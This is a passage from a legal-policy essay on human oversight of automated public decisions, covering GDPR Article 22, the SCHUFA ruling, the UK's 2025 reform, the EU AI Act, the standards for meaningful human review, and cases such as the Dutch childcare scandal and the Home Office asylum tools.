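If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to provide safeguards that at least let the person give her side, challenge the decision and have a human intervene. Article 22(4) allows automated decisions to use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. The person must have suitable protection in either case.

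Under these safeguards, a claimant can ask for a person to review the computer's decision only after receiving it. The human is therefore on the loop at most, and only for claimants who ask.

### When a law authorises the decision

Public bodies mostly rely on the second exception, under which a legislature authorises the automation, because they can seldom use the first (contract) or the third (consent). A woman who applies for subsistence benefit is not making a contract with the city, and she can hardly refuse consent freely if she needs the money for rent.

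The safeguards listed in Article 22(3), including the right to human intervention, apply only to automated decisions based on a contract or consent. If a law authorises the decision instead, Article 22 requires that law to contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but does not specify any. The drafters could have been clearer, since the EU's directive on data protection in policing, adopted on the same day, requires any law that authorises automated decisions to include at least a right to human intervention.

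The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the gap in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which mainly concerned credit scores. The court drew on the recitals to set out what an authorising law must contain. The law must require the organisation to use appropriate statistical procedures, keep the risk of error low and prevent discrimination. It must also allow people to obtain human intervention, state their view and challenge the decision. A benefit claimant should therefore have the same basic rights as a bank customer, although the claimant's rights are set out in the judgment and not in the article itself.

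National legislatures have filled in the details differently. Germany has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017, if a law permits them and an official would have had no discretion or room for judgement. A computer may calculate a fixed fee but not decide whether a hardship is severe enough to deserve an exception. German tax offices may also issue assessments automatically. A taxpayer who thinks her case is unusual can explain why in a special field of the return, and an official must then deal with it. Officials must also fully check a random sample of returns.

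The free-text field is a good idea, because it brings in a person before the decision and adds no work for the office when a return is ordinary. But it depends on taxpayers recognising that their case is unusual, and someone whose employer has reported the wrong salary may not know there is anything to explain.

A 2018 French law lets public authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone, but they must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm was applied to their case. They may not use an algorithm to decide an administrative appeal. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, added that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control. Dutch law allows automated decisions for public tasks only if they involve no profiling, which excludes risk scores but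 can permit calculating a benefit.

These laws partly address Danaher's fear that governments would drift into using systems nobody understands. The German and French rules keep such systems out of the decisions where they would most harm comprehension, but only when a computer would decide alone. Much looser rules apply when an official reads a risk score before deciding.

### SCHUFA and the score behind the decision

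SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that Article 22 did not apply because it only produced a number and the bank made the decision.

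The Court rejected this on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have got an explanation from either company, because the bank that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, said it had decided nothing. The Court also settled the old dispute about the nature of the right, holding that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle. An organisation can therefore break it even if nobody has objected.

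Public bodies often divide the work in the same way, with a contractor or central data unit producing the scores and a local office acting on them. After SCHUFA, Article 22 can apply even if someone at the local office signs the decision. The Court did not quantify how heavily an office must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. In the German case, the bank almost always refused applicants with low scores. If a caseworker departs from the score in a third of her cases, her decisions presumably fall outside Article 22, but many offices will rely on scores more than she does and less than the bank did.

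Officials may draw strongly on a score because they are lazy or because it is nearly always right, and the test treats both cases alike. Oddly, this means that the better a program becomes, the more likely a court is to treat its output as the decision. That is probably right from the claimant's point of view, since she has little chance of persuading a caseworker to reject an accurate score and needs a way to challenge the score itself.

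### Explaining the logic

People can only challenge a decision if they know something about how the organisation reached it. Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR therefore require organisations that take automated decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to explain the decision's significance and likely consequences for the person. For years it was unclear how much organisations had to disclose.

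A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending her the formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

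This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Pamuk criticised. The phone customer could find out that an old address had lowered her score and get the record corrected, but she would not learn whether a phone company should consider old addresses. The Court was interpreting a right of individual access, so it had no reason to demand the public justification that Pamuk wants.

The ruling also makes trade secrecy less of an obstacle. A company that claims secrecy must now give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the guidance in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper answer. Eric Loomis never saw how COMPAS had calculated his score. A European in a comparable position would have a better argument, at least in matters the GDPR covers, which do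 not include criminal sentencing.

### The British reversal

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after it left the EU, but its governments soon sought looser rules. A consultation document described the article's operation as uncertain and raised the possibility of removing it. ITPro's *UK gov urged to protect human right to review AI decisions* reports that BCS, the professional body for computing, objected that removing it was unwise while AI was still in its infancy.

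The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Article 22B keeps a restriction on decisions that use sensitive data, and Article 22C lists the safeguards for all significant automated decisions. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on matters including what counts as meaningful involvement.

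The main change is that an organisation can now automate a significant decision without meeting one of the three exceptions, provided that it offers the safeguards and the decision doesn't use sensitive data. For a public body, this means that Parliament no longer has to authorise the automation itself. A council still needs a legal power to decide on a local tax discount and a lawful basis for using the data, but it doesn't need a separate law allowing a computer to make the decision. Disability benefit decisions still fall under the stricter rule because they require health data.

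British claimants have lost protection against automated decisions, but the safeguards available afterwards are clearer than they used to be. Samiul Huq (2026) lists them in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* as rights to be informed about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. They apply whether or not a law authorised the decision, so British law has no gap like the one in Article 22(3).

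How much she has lost depends on whether the old prohibition ever had any effect. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the act had "decimated" people's protections, according to Computer Weekly. That seems too strong where public bodies are concerned, since Parliament could always authorise a system it liked. But a minister had to defend the system in public before anyone used it, and individual complaints are a poor substitute for that debate.

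Samiul Huq points out that the safeguards in the British reform, like those in the European rule, do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced it. A claimant challenging such a decision has to rely on general public law, including an official's duty to inquire properly before deciding.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights described the legal landscape as "patchy and confused" and noted that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. It called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also wanted the companies that build the systems to carry more of the responsibility, because they can currently pass liability on to the bodies that use them. The government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI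 seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems by risk and applies even where an official makes the final decision. Its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits and some uses in policing, migration and the courts.

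Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

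Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Under Article 26(11), it must also tell people when it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them. Article 86 gives anyone significantly harmed by such a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

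For claimants, Article 86 is the most important addition, because it does not depend on the word "solely". A woman whose caseworker read a risk score and then refused her benefit could ask what part the score had played. The AI Act would not give her a right to a second decision by a human, so after an official explained the refusal, she would have to challenge it under ordinary administrative law.

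The AI Act also does not cover some systems that the GDPR covers. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not apply to Amsterdam's benefit calculator. Under its recitals, systems that tax and customs authorities use for administrative proceedings do not fall in the high-risk category for law enforcement. The oversight rules might therefore not apply at all to Danaher's tax audit program, the example with which this debate began.

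None of the high-risk rules is yet in effect. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to Heuking's *AI Omnibus 2026* (2026), the European Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The Commission had wanted to tie the date to the completion of technical standards, but Parliament insisted on a fixed one. The right to an explanation in Article 86 will probably be of little use until then, since it covers only systems on the high-risk list.

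The sixteen months matter because agencies are buying systems in the meantime. As passed in 2024, the act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the systems they already had comply. A city that installs a benefit model before the sixteen months are up could therefore run it for several years without appointing a trained overseer.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The postponement was one of two proposals the Commission published on 19 November 2025. The other, usually called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and is still under negotiation. The Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a sentence saying that such a decision "may be" based solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applies.

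The new wording is logically equivalent to the old, just as "you may enter only with a ticket" keeps out the same people as "you may not enter without a ticket". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) still objected to it in a joint opinion in February 2026. They noted that the Court had read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, and feared that the change would lead people to interpret the exceptions too broadly. They suggested saying instead that a significant decision "shall not be based solely on automated processing" unless an exception applies. They also wanted the recitals to confirm that individuals could still invoke the article as a right.

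Their worry is reasonable. Courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and a company lawyer will start from a different assumption if the regulation begins with a list of permitted decisions instead of a ban. But the rewording would have mattered less to public bodies than to companies, because they would still have needed a law to authorise their systems.

Under the Commission's second change, a decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether" a human could have taken it. Without a clarification like this, a strict reader could argue that automation is never necessary, since a bank could always hire more staff. The EDPB and EDPS accepted the aim but preferred to keep the phrase in a recital, because they thought it would confuse people in the article itself. They also insisted that an organisation should have to use any less intrusive method that worked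 equally well, whether automated or not.

National governments were less keen on the rewriting. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the campaign network EDRi, found that the Council's first compromise appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22's structure. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a statement in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that the second compromise was practically the same as the current article and would do nothing to make fully automated decisions fit for the future.

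The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft dated 21 May, again gave people "the right not to be subject to" automated decisions. According to a recital, an organisation may automate a contractual decision even if a human could take it. The draft still listed the right to human intervention only for contracts and consent, so claimants facing an automated public decision would have to keep relying on the SCHUFA judgment, although adding a few words would have fixed this.

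The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes its provisions on personal data, AI training, cookies and reporting cyber incidents, but does not mention Article 22. This is consistent with a text that leaves Article 22 largely unchanged, but an omission from a news summary is weak evidence of what the governments agreed. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position and that the European Parliament should settle its own in February. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), a joint draft report published by two parliamentary committees in June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier text. The Council's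 drafts suggest that governments are reluctant to accept the Commission's version of Article 22, but Parliament could still take a different view.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's federal government bases its rules on the harm that a wrong decision could do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers systems that support officials as well as those that replace them. Before using a system, a department answers a long questionnaire about it and the people it affects, and the answers determine the system's impact level. The four levels range from I, where the effects are slight, brief and reversible, to IV, where they are very serious and irreversible.

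A computer may decide alone at levels I and II, but at levels III and IV people must intervene at specified points in the process and a human must take the final decision. In Baum and Laux's terms, the Canadian government requires a human in the loop for grave decisions but not for the rest. This seems a more sensible use of officials' time than a rule that treats a refused parking permit and a refused asylum claim alike if both have legal effects.

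The questionnaire is the scheme's weak point because the department that wants the system also fills it in. An official who has spent two years on a project has a reason to rate its effects as "moderate". Publishing the assessment makes this harder to get away with. The directive is also an instruction from the Treasury Board to departments, so a person who thinks her case deserved a human decision cannot rely on it as she could on a statute.

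The United States has no general federal right to human review, but constitutional due process provides some of the same protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their benefits. An impartial person has to preside and give reasons based on the evidence. This duty would very likely still apply if a state used a program to select the people to cut off.

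The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, also issues instructions on AI to federal agencies. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's instructions with memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce safeguards, including human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum dropped the Biden administration's request that agencies let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements for a particular system. As in Canada, a claimant would find it hard to sue on the basis of an internal instruction.

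Some states have gone further in regulating private companies. California's rules on automated decisions impose duties on businesses from January 2027, but not on the state's own welfare offices.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine instead

All these laws assume that a human decision is worth having. The American legal scholar Aziz Huq disputed this in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), where he considered four possible general justifications for the right.

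One argument for a right to a human decision is accuracy, but machines predict better than people at some tasks, and there such a right would lead to more mistakes. Another is that people want to take part in decisions and hear the reasons for them. Huq replied that many human decisions offer neither, and that an agency can let people submit information to an automated procedure. A third argument is that machines treat people as members of a group and ignore their individuality, but officials also generalise when they judge a claimant by others they have met. The last argument is that automated decisions can harm society at large. This may be a good reason to restrict a particular system, but it does not show that each individual should have a right to a human decision.

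Huq concluded that people would be better off with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Statisticians call a score calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens. If a program gives claims a 30 per cent chance of containing a mistake, about 30 in every 100 of them should contain one. Huq used the phrase more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality, and thought that courts should be able to enforce the right.

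His proposal would help people whom Article 22 tends not to protect. A right to human intervention benefits those who know about it, have time to write a letter and can explain what went wrong. If a court orders an agency to repair a biased model, the repair also helps claimants who never opened the agency's letter. The agency also avoids paying a reviewer to look at every file.

The broader meaning is necessary because a statistically calibrated score can still place very unequal burdens on people. Suppose a program gives each claim either a 10 or a 50 per cent chance of containing a mistake, and both figures are correct in each of two districts. The higher score goes to 200 of 1,000 claims in the first district and 600 of 1,000 in the second. If the office investigates every claim with the higher score, it will investigate 100 of the 820 people in the first district whose claims had no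 mistakes, or about 12 per cent. In the second district, it will investigate 300 of 660, or about 45 per cent.

Better programming cannot remove every conflict of this kind. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a score calibrated for two groups cannot also balance errors between them, unless the predicted outcome is equally common in both groups or the prediction is perfect. A court that enforced Huq's right would therefore have to choose which kind of equality to protect. That choice is political, although the term "well-calibrated" makes it sound more technical than it is. Pamuk wants public bodies to justify such choices openly.

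Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's case for role-reversibility still stands after Huq's survey of justifications, because it doesn't depend on accuracy or explanation. But it does little to show that someone should have a right to human review when a computer has miscalculated her housing benefit.

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban emphasise contesting a decision. I think this is the wrong stage at which to use fewer people, as the housing benefit example shows.

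Suppose the program has confused a claimant with another woman of the same name and counted that woman's wages as hers. A model can be perfectly calibrated across a million claims and still make an error that leaves her without rent money. Huq could answer that the right he proposes includes due process, which would let her correct the record and have the program run again. That works if the form has a field for her problem. Otherwise, someone has to read her letter, believe her and have the authority to change the result.

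## What makes human involvement meaningful

Whoever reads that letter can help the claimant only if she has the power to change the result and can find out that the wages belong to someone else. The rules on automated decisions do not apply where human involvement was "meaningful", so a stricter definition of that word gives more people the special safeguards.

### The threshold problem

Suppose three councils use the same program to decide applications for a local tax discount. The first lets the program decide alone, so it must tell applicants this and have a person review the decision if they ask. The second pays a clerk to confirm 600 of the program's decisions a day, which leaves her 45 seconds for each. In the third, an officer reads every file and treats the program's answer as advice. If the clerk's work counts as meaningful involvement, the second council doesn't have to provide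 the safeguards required of the first. Its applicants are then worse off than the first council's, because nobody has really considered their cases and they have no specific right to have a person do so.

The council has good reasons to hire her. Her salary may cost less than handling every request for a review. If the decisions use health data, which the law seldom lets a computer decide on alone, her presence may also make the program lawful. EU regulators warned in their 2017 guidelines that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". But the council is the first to judge whether its own clerk's involvement is fabricated, and applicants see only a letter with a name at the bottom.

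The idea behind the threshold is sensible, because someone whose file an officer has properly considered is in much the same position as people were before councils had computers, when they relied on ordinary appeals. But the threshold makes too much depend on a yes-or-no answer to a question of degree. Legislators could raise the standard, or attach some safeguards to any program that materially influences a decision, much as Canada's directive covers systems that assist officials. The second option seems better for duties that take little effort, such as telling people what the program recommended. A council that owed these duties anyway would gain less by hiring someone to approve the program's recommendations without considering them. A second full review for everyone would be harder to justify where an officer has already read the file.

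### Five conditions

Under the guidelines, a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, expands this into a long list of practical questions. Most concern the reviewer's authority, information, competence and time, or whether she actually considers the case. The regulator published its final guidance that July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

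Authority is necessary, but it may be useless if it exists only on paper. The draft describes a manager who receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but has never been told how to correct the system. In Poland, job centre staff rarely went against the profiling algorithm. Their handbook stated that the system recorded every change they made, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check.

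Software can discourage officials from disagreeing with it by making disagreement more work. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* objects to "design nudges" in two Home Office tools. Training manuals for one of them suggested that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but could accept one with a click. An official with 50 recommendations to get through therefore has a reason to accept them.

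A reviewer also needs information, starting with facts about the person that the program lacks or cannot interpret. The Dutch draft mentions a misplaced comma that turns an ordinary sum into an enormous one, and an address field left empty because the person lives at a protected address. An algorithm may treat either as a sign of fraud.

The official may also need to know why the program selected a particular person, though this is less obvious. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) says she must in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice to the government on the selection of tax returns. The tax office's rules select returns on general assumptions, for example that first-time home owners often make mistakes. An official who knows the rule can check whether the assumption holds for the taxpayer, and her decision then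 falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. If she does not know how the rule works, the authority considers her involvement insufficient. It takes the same view of human involvement in a home visit that in effect only the computer chose. Such a visit is unlawful without a specific legal basis, which strengthens the case of a claimant who is investigated because a program flagged them.

An official could do without this knowledge by deciding the whole case from scratch and never seeing the score. The decision would be hers, but the office would lose the time it had hoped to save. Telling her that a claim is "high risk" without saying why is worse, because she then has a reason to be suspicious but no way to test the suspicion.

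Reviewers also need to be competent, though no single official needs every skill. The Dutch draft includes questions about whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, whether they understand roughly how it reaches its results and whether they know basic statistics. A welfare officer who knows the benefit rules can work with a colleague who knows the model, an arrangement the draft calls "team-in-the-loop". But the officer may assume her colleague has checked the model, while he assumes she will notice anything strange.

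Meaningful review does not require a fixed amount of time. An official can spot a misplaced comma in seconds but may need a day to establish whether a couple who live apart still count as one household. The Dutch authority accepts that there is no ideal figure and asks, among other things, about the minimum number of files officials must finish each day. These minimums are probably a better sign of trouble than average review times, because someone who must finish 60 files a day cannot spend an afternoon on one of them.

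The timing of the review also matters. According to the 2024 advice, a person must step in after the computer's decision but before it takes effect. If a review starts after the office has stopped someone's payments, even a thorough one comes too late to help them pay that month's rent.

Even when the other conditions are met, an official can sign without reading, so she must also consider the case. The other conditions mainly serve to make this possible. Regulators cannot observe her considering it, so they have to infer it from her working conditions and from traces such as notes, corrections and requests for documents. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, suggests that reviewers should reach a different outcome from the program often enough to show that they can. But careful review of an accurate program could fail this test. If the program is right 99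 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer will change only one decision in 100, and a lazy reviewer who changes one at random will have the same override rate. The Dutch authority more cautiously treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation. It also suggests deliberately giving the reviewer some wrong outputs to see whether she objects.

### Apparent involvement, tracking and tracing

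The regulators' requirement that human involvement be more than a "token gesture" is flexible enough to apply to both a tax office and a taxi company, but it identifies inadequate involvement more clearly than adequate involvement. It also focuses on the reviewer, while two academic accounts consider more of the setting in which she works.

In *Strange Loops*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser (2019) distinguished between whether a human is in the loop and whether one appears to be. They called it "skeuomorphic humanity" when a human seems to decide but does not. A skeuomorph is a feature kept only for show, like the shutter click of a phone camera. In the opposite case, "faux automation", people do work that appears to be done by a machine.

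The clerk with 45 seconds per file is an example of skeuomorphic humanity, and the distinction helps explain why she may do harm even if she changes no decisions. An applicant who believes that an official weighed his case will dispute her judgement and may never ask how the program works, although the mistake is in the program. If the decision had been openly automated, he would at least have known where to look. But the distinction does not establish how much a reviewer must do for her involvement to count as actual, so a court would still need something like the five conditions.

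Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) developed a broader account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, with weapons particularly in mind. They set two conditions, and neither requires a person to approve each action:

- **Tracking:** the system, including the people in it, responds to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of the situation.
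- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

A benefit system fails at tracking if its result doesn't respond to a fact that should change it, such as whose wages the program has counted. A simple calculator could pass without anyone reviewing its sums, provided it applied the rules correctly and someone who understood it was responsible for it. This fits the common-sense view that having a person sign off on correct arithmetic adds little.

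The tracking condition is less helpful when the people in charge have bad reasons. In one of the Dutch draft's examples, a firm that assesses insurance claims tells both its designers and its human assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The system may respond perfectly to those instructions. To condemn it, one has to count fairness to policyholders among the relevant reasons. In harder cases people will disagree about which reasons are relevant, though a public body can at least start from a statute.

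Tracing bears on a disagreement about who should answer for mistakes. CAIDP, a policy organisation, told the Dutch authority that human intervention must be "accountable" as well as active, informed and empowered. The effect of accountability depends largely on what reviewers have to account for. The Polish staff feared having to explain their corrections, so more accountability of that kind would have made them even less willing to make any. Under tracing, responsibility can rest with the manager who bought the system or the designer who chose its variables. That seems fairer, although a claimant who wants the decision in her case changed this week still needs someone she can reach.

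### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines a risk classification model that the Dutch tax authorities used to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. An official checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system gave her no information about why a score was high. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that one of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families, and the scandal brought down the government.

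The official had a warning she could not test. If she had known that foreign citizenship had raised a mother's score, she could have disregarded the score or complained about the model. By the standard the Dutch authority set out in 2024, she was not meaningfully involved, however long she spent on the file. To the mother, however, it looked as though an official had found something wrong with her application.

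Telling officials the reasons would not have prevented the scandal. The tax authorities read the law as requiring parents to repay a full year's benefit if they could not prove they had paid a small part of the childcare costs themselves. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld that reading until 2019. In one notorious case, officials stopped payments to about 300 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency. People started that investigation, and they could have met every condition for meaningful involvement and still applied the same harsh rule.

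The tracking condition identifies this fault better than the test for a token reviewer, because the size of a parent's mistake was relevant but made almost no difference to what she had to repay. The tracing condition also directs attention to whoever thought citizenship was a suitable risk factor, a decision made long before any official opened a file. The scandal is evidence that reviewers are of little use when the policy they apply is unjust. It is weaker evidence that algorithms need human review, although commentators often cite it as proof of that.

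### The Home Office's asylum tools

The British Home Office uses two AI tools in asylum cases, neither of which produces a score. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, describe both as running on the language model GPT-4o. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, and the other lets caseworkers search official documents about the applicant's country. Both write new text, so they can leave out facts that matter. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, reports that the search tool was fully in use by July 2025 and that the summaries followed in April 2026. SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* reports that officials call both "aiding tools" that merely support caseworkers.

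A caseworker still decides each asylum claim. British law would seldom let a computer decide one alone, because these claims usually involve sensitive data about religion, ethnicity or politics. The caseworker has the authority to grant or refuse protection and need not follow any recommendation, but she lacks some of the information she needs.

Suppose an applicant mentions, thirty pages into her interview transcript, that the police came for her brother after she fled, and the summary omits it. The caseworker may weigh the summary carefully and never consider the fact that should have decided the claim. Reading the whole transcript would use up the time the tool was meant to save, which the Home Office's own evaluation put at 23 minutes a case. The pilots ran between May and December 2024, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. SOAS reports that nearly one in ten of the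 summaries were so flawed that they had to be removed. Somebody caught those flaws, but in daily use a caseworker who reads only the summary cannot tell what it has left out.

Whether this involvement is meaningful depends on how strictly we read the guidelines. A caseworker who relies on the summary has not considered all the relevant data, but she is not just approving the tool's decision, because the tool doesn't propose one. The Home Office could test for tracking by adding or removing an important fact in old transcripts and checking whether caseworkers who use the summaries change their decisions as often as those who read the full interview. This would show more than asking caseworkers whether they feel in control.

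SOAS also reports that the Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses the tools in their cases. An applicant who knew could ask to see the summary and point out anything it left out. As it is, she may reasonably believe that the person who refused her claim had read everything she said.

One principle of the government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, is meaningful human control at the right stages. Open Rights Group says the Home Office confirmed that it had not followed the Playbook's principles, and that it referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots came before the Playbook, but the full rollout of both tools came after it.

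In its *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), Open Rights Group accepted that AI might reduce costs but said that this should never justify weakening basic legal protections. The opinion concluded that the tools may breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality, according to EIN. In October, PYMNTS's *UK Home Office Scrutinized For AI Use in Asylum Cases* (2026) reported that the Home Office faced a possible investigation after the group's research raised questions about accuracy, transparency and safeguards. A campaign group's legal opinion is not a court judgment, but the argument about omitted facts is strong, and the Home Office could answer it by publishing how often the summaries now in use leave out something important.

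### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software decide when drivers lost access to its platform. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that, between 2018 and 2022, the system deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to a human rights organisation. Uber has appealed and says that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

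CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, attributes the finding against Uber to the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber could lawfully have collected ratings and removed bad drivers if a person had properly decided each case. The fine shows that having no reviewer can be expensive, but not how good a reviewer has to be, so a cautious company might respond by hiring a clerk who has 45 seconds to review each file.

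An earlier dispute between Uber and some of its drivers tested more directly whether human involvement was meaningful. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the evidence of fraud before it dismissed the drivers. An Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the court of appeal found that Uber had not shown the team's involvement to be much more than symbolic. Who has to prove meaningful involvement may therefore matter as much as how the law defines it. A driver or a claimant cannot see how cases are reviewed, whereas the organisation can produce its instructions, workloads and case notes. If the organisation loses whenever it cannot produce them, relying on a token reviewer becomes much riskier.

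### The duty to ask whether the tool works

English public law offers some protection where data protection safeguards do not apply. Samiul Huq bases his argument on a 1976 House of Lords decision about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives, but after an election a new council chose to keep them. The education secretary doubted that it could select pupils in time, since teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the old plan. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had never established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers, so he had not informed himself adequately.

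Samiul Huq argues that this duty to inquire should extend to the AI system itself when it materially influences a decision. A public authority should establish not only the facts of the case but also whether the system is suitable for the task and how reliable it is. How much it must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. An authority could presumably test a system once and give its officials the results, so that they would not each need the statistical expertise to assess it.

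Homelessness decisions show why suitability and reliability are different. English councils owe more help to homeless people in "priority need", which includes people who are vulnerable because of mental illness. Suppose a council trains a tool on its past decisions, and the tool recommends treating a man as not vulnerable. Even if the tool predicts very accurately what the council's officers would have said, it is unsuitable if those officers applied the wrong test, because the legal question is whether he is vulnerable. A tool that applies the right test may still be unreliable for people like him, for example if it cannot read the handwritten letters in which doctors describe their patients' illnesses.

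If the man asks the council to review its decision, the law requires an officer to reconsider the case actively and independently, as Local Government Lawyer's *How AI could rewrite homelessness law* points out. Simply running the same tool again would hardly meet that requirement.

Courts apply only light scrutiny to whether an authority has met its duty to inquire. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said that the choice of what inquiries to make is mainly the authority's. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, which lawyers call the *Wednesbury* standard. Paul Craig, a leading writer on administrative law, questions whether this is enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests more searching review where AI endangers fundamental rights or other important interests.

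Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate because, if an authority relies substantially on a recommendation, information about the system may become so central that deciding without it is irrational. He can also cite a 2019 immigration case in which the Court of Appeal said that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. His approach would be easier for a judge to adopt, since it needs no new test. But a council that had read only the supplier's brochure could say it had made inquiries, and a judge applying *Wednesbury* might feel bound to accept this. Craig's approach would make it easier to ask what tests the council had seen and whether those tests included people like the applicant.

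The difference between the two standards is probably small in asylum cases, because English judges already apply "anxious scrutiny" to decisions that put someone's life or liberty at risk. It is larger for housing and benefits, where Craig's standard looks preferable, since a wrong decision can leave someone sleeping outside. In a lecture, the Supreme Court judge Sales (2025) explored how far judicial review is currently suited to scrutinising AI. Public bodies must disclose the relevant facts once a judicial review is under way, but under either standard, an applicant who does not know that an official used a tool has no reason to begin one on that ground.

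## Whether human reviewers catch the errors of algorithms

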